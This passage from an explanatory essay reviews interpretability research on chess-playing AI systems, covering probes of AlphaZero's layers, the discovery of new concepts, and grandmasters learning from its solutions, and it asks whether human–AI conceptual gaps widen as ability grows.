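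The probes also cover only part of the network. Most stopped improving about halfway through its 20 layers, so later layers are either choosing moves or computing something outside the list of concepts. When the researchers split the activity of those layers into recurring patterns, they could not explain most of the patterns. A probe can combine many activations, so its success doesn't show that a single unit represents the concept. It also doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

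Different training runs of AlphaZero also led to different move choices. In one standard opening, Black has two replies that many players now consider equally good. One run gave the first reply a probability of 92.8%, and another gave it 5.5%. Equally well-trained systems can therefore behave differently, though this does not refute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns internal representations.

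### Later layers are not stronger players

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. In early layers, they could detect six concepts, such as control of the centre and knights on secure squares, with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was usually between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance.

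They conclude that the network's thinking becomes less human as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of one finished network, and layer 15 is closer to the output than layer 2, not a stronger player. Near the output, the network has to represent a move and may no longer need the reasons for it. The result is therefore evidence about depth. Testing the effect of capability would require comparing weaker and stronger versions of the network.

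Lomasov and colleagues' second experiment tests how general the network's concepts are. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in random places, so memorised openings are useless. Probes fitted on ordinary chess recognised secure knights 84% of the time in ordinary positions but 72% of the time in Chess960. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, though part of the drop could come from the probes, which were fitted only on ordinary chess.

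### Looking for concepts that people lack

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already know how to define. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and can be taught to another player, and represent it as a direction in a layer's activity.

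Their method has four steps:

1. **Find difficult positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games on which two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Concepts that matter here are probably ones AlphaZero learned late.
2. **Find a direction.** For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a direction, using as few neurons as possible, along which activity was consistently higher in the preferred line. They also looked for the reverse, since a plan may aim to prevent something.
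3. **Check that it can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Check that it is new.** They tried to rebuild the direction from the main patterns of activity that human games produce in the network, and then from those that AlphaZero's games produce. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better, which removed another 27.1%.

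Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the third step and 17 or 18 the fourth.

The researchers had some reason to expect new concepts. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games. But human players might understand an idea that doesn't appear in their games, because they reject it as too risky or rarely reach positions where it applies.

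### A queen for a knight and a bishop

In a position that illustrates one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the black king's defences by drawing the pawn forward. White can then give up the queen, usually worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop together worth six, a sacrifice that would lose without the weakness.

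Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but using them together for a long-term advantage, in a position where players would not think of it, is new. In a second example of the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to open lines near its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two examples have in common, so a person could follow every move in both and still have no name for the concept.

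They suggest that human players learn which ideas suit which kinds of position, while AlphaZero learned its own connections between ideas and positions. If so, much of the gap in chess may be about when to apply familiar ideas, which is probably easier to learn than a new idea.

### What four grandmasters can show

To find out whether people could learn these concepts, the researchers recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

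Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, which differed from person to person. For each concept, they solved four puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved four new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
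| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 points and the average over all concepts both fit 7 of 16. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If the concepts are independent, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32, and the 95% confidence interval is at least as wide as about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

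It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a strong player might simply start looking for stranger moves after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, though they think players at this level are less prone to this because they already look for unusual moves. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style because he had analysed its games as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' study.

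A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have settled the matter. The researchers ran this control with an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, and the student learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept. They had too few grandmasters to do the same with people, and they describe the human results as a proof of concept.

The study therefore makes it plausible that experts can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge from examples alone. It does not estimate how much they could learn, because the selection process kept only concepts that another network had learned. It also does not show whether the gap grows with strength, which would require counting new concepts in weaker and stronger versions of AlphaZero.

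### Solutions without explanations

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because physics aims to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises his views from an excerpt of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*.

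Been Kim of Google DeepMind, a co-author of both AlphaZero studies, is more hopeful that people can be taught. She draws on an idea from education research, that learners make most progress on things just beyond what they can do alone. According to Newsroom America, the magazine doubts that success in chess will carry over to science. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and while a grandmaster can win with an idea he cannot put into words, scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues.

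Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words for machine concepts. Schut and colleagues give a reason to agree: ordinary words already have meanings, so any description that uses them will make a new concept sound like old ones. For example, "Provoke a weakness, then sacrifice the queen" sounds like something every strong player knows, and it leaves out when to do it.

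People usually name a concept after they understand it, though, as they did with InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. A word for AlphaZero's concept would help only people who could already recognise new examples of it, so new words complement Kim's teaching experiments but can't replace them.

### Where anyone has measured a trend

Whether the gap widens with ability depends on which gap one means, and for one of them nobody seems to have measured a trend.

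| Kind of gap | Trend with ability |
|---|---|
| How vision networks group everyday objects | Almost none with accuracy or size |
| Which parts of a picture vision networks rely on | Wider among the most accurate networks, but training on human data can narrow it |
| Whether known chess concepts are readable in AlphaZero | Mostly narrower as it improved, with some signs of a later reversal |
| How many useful concepts a system has that experts lack | Not measured |

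Olah's prediction that concepts become stranger beyond human level applies mainly to the last row. The reversal in AlphaZero is the closest test of it, but may be due more to the limits of Stockfish's formulas than to alien concepts.
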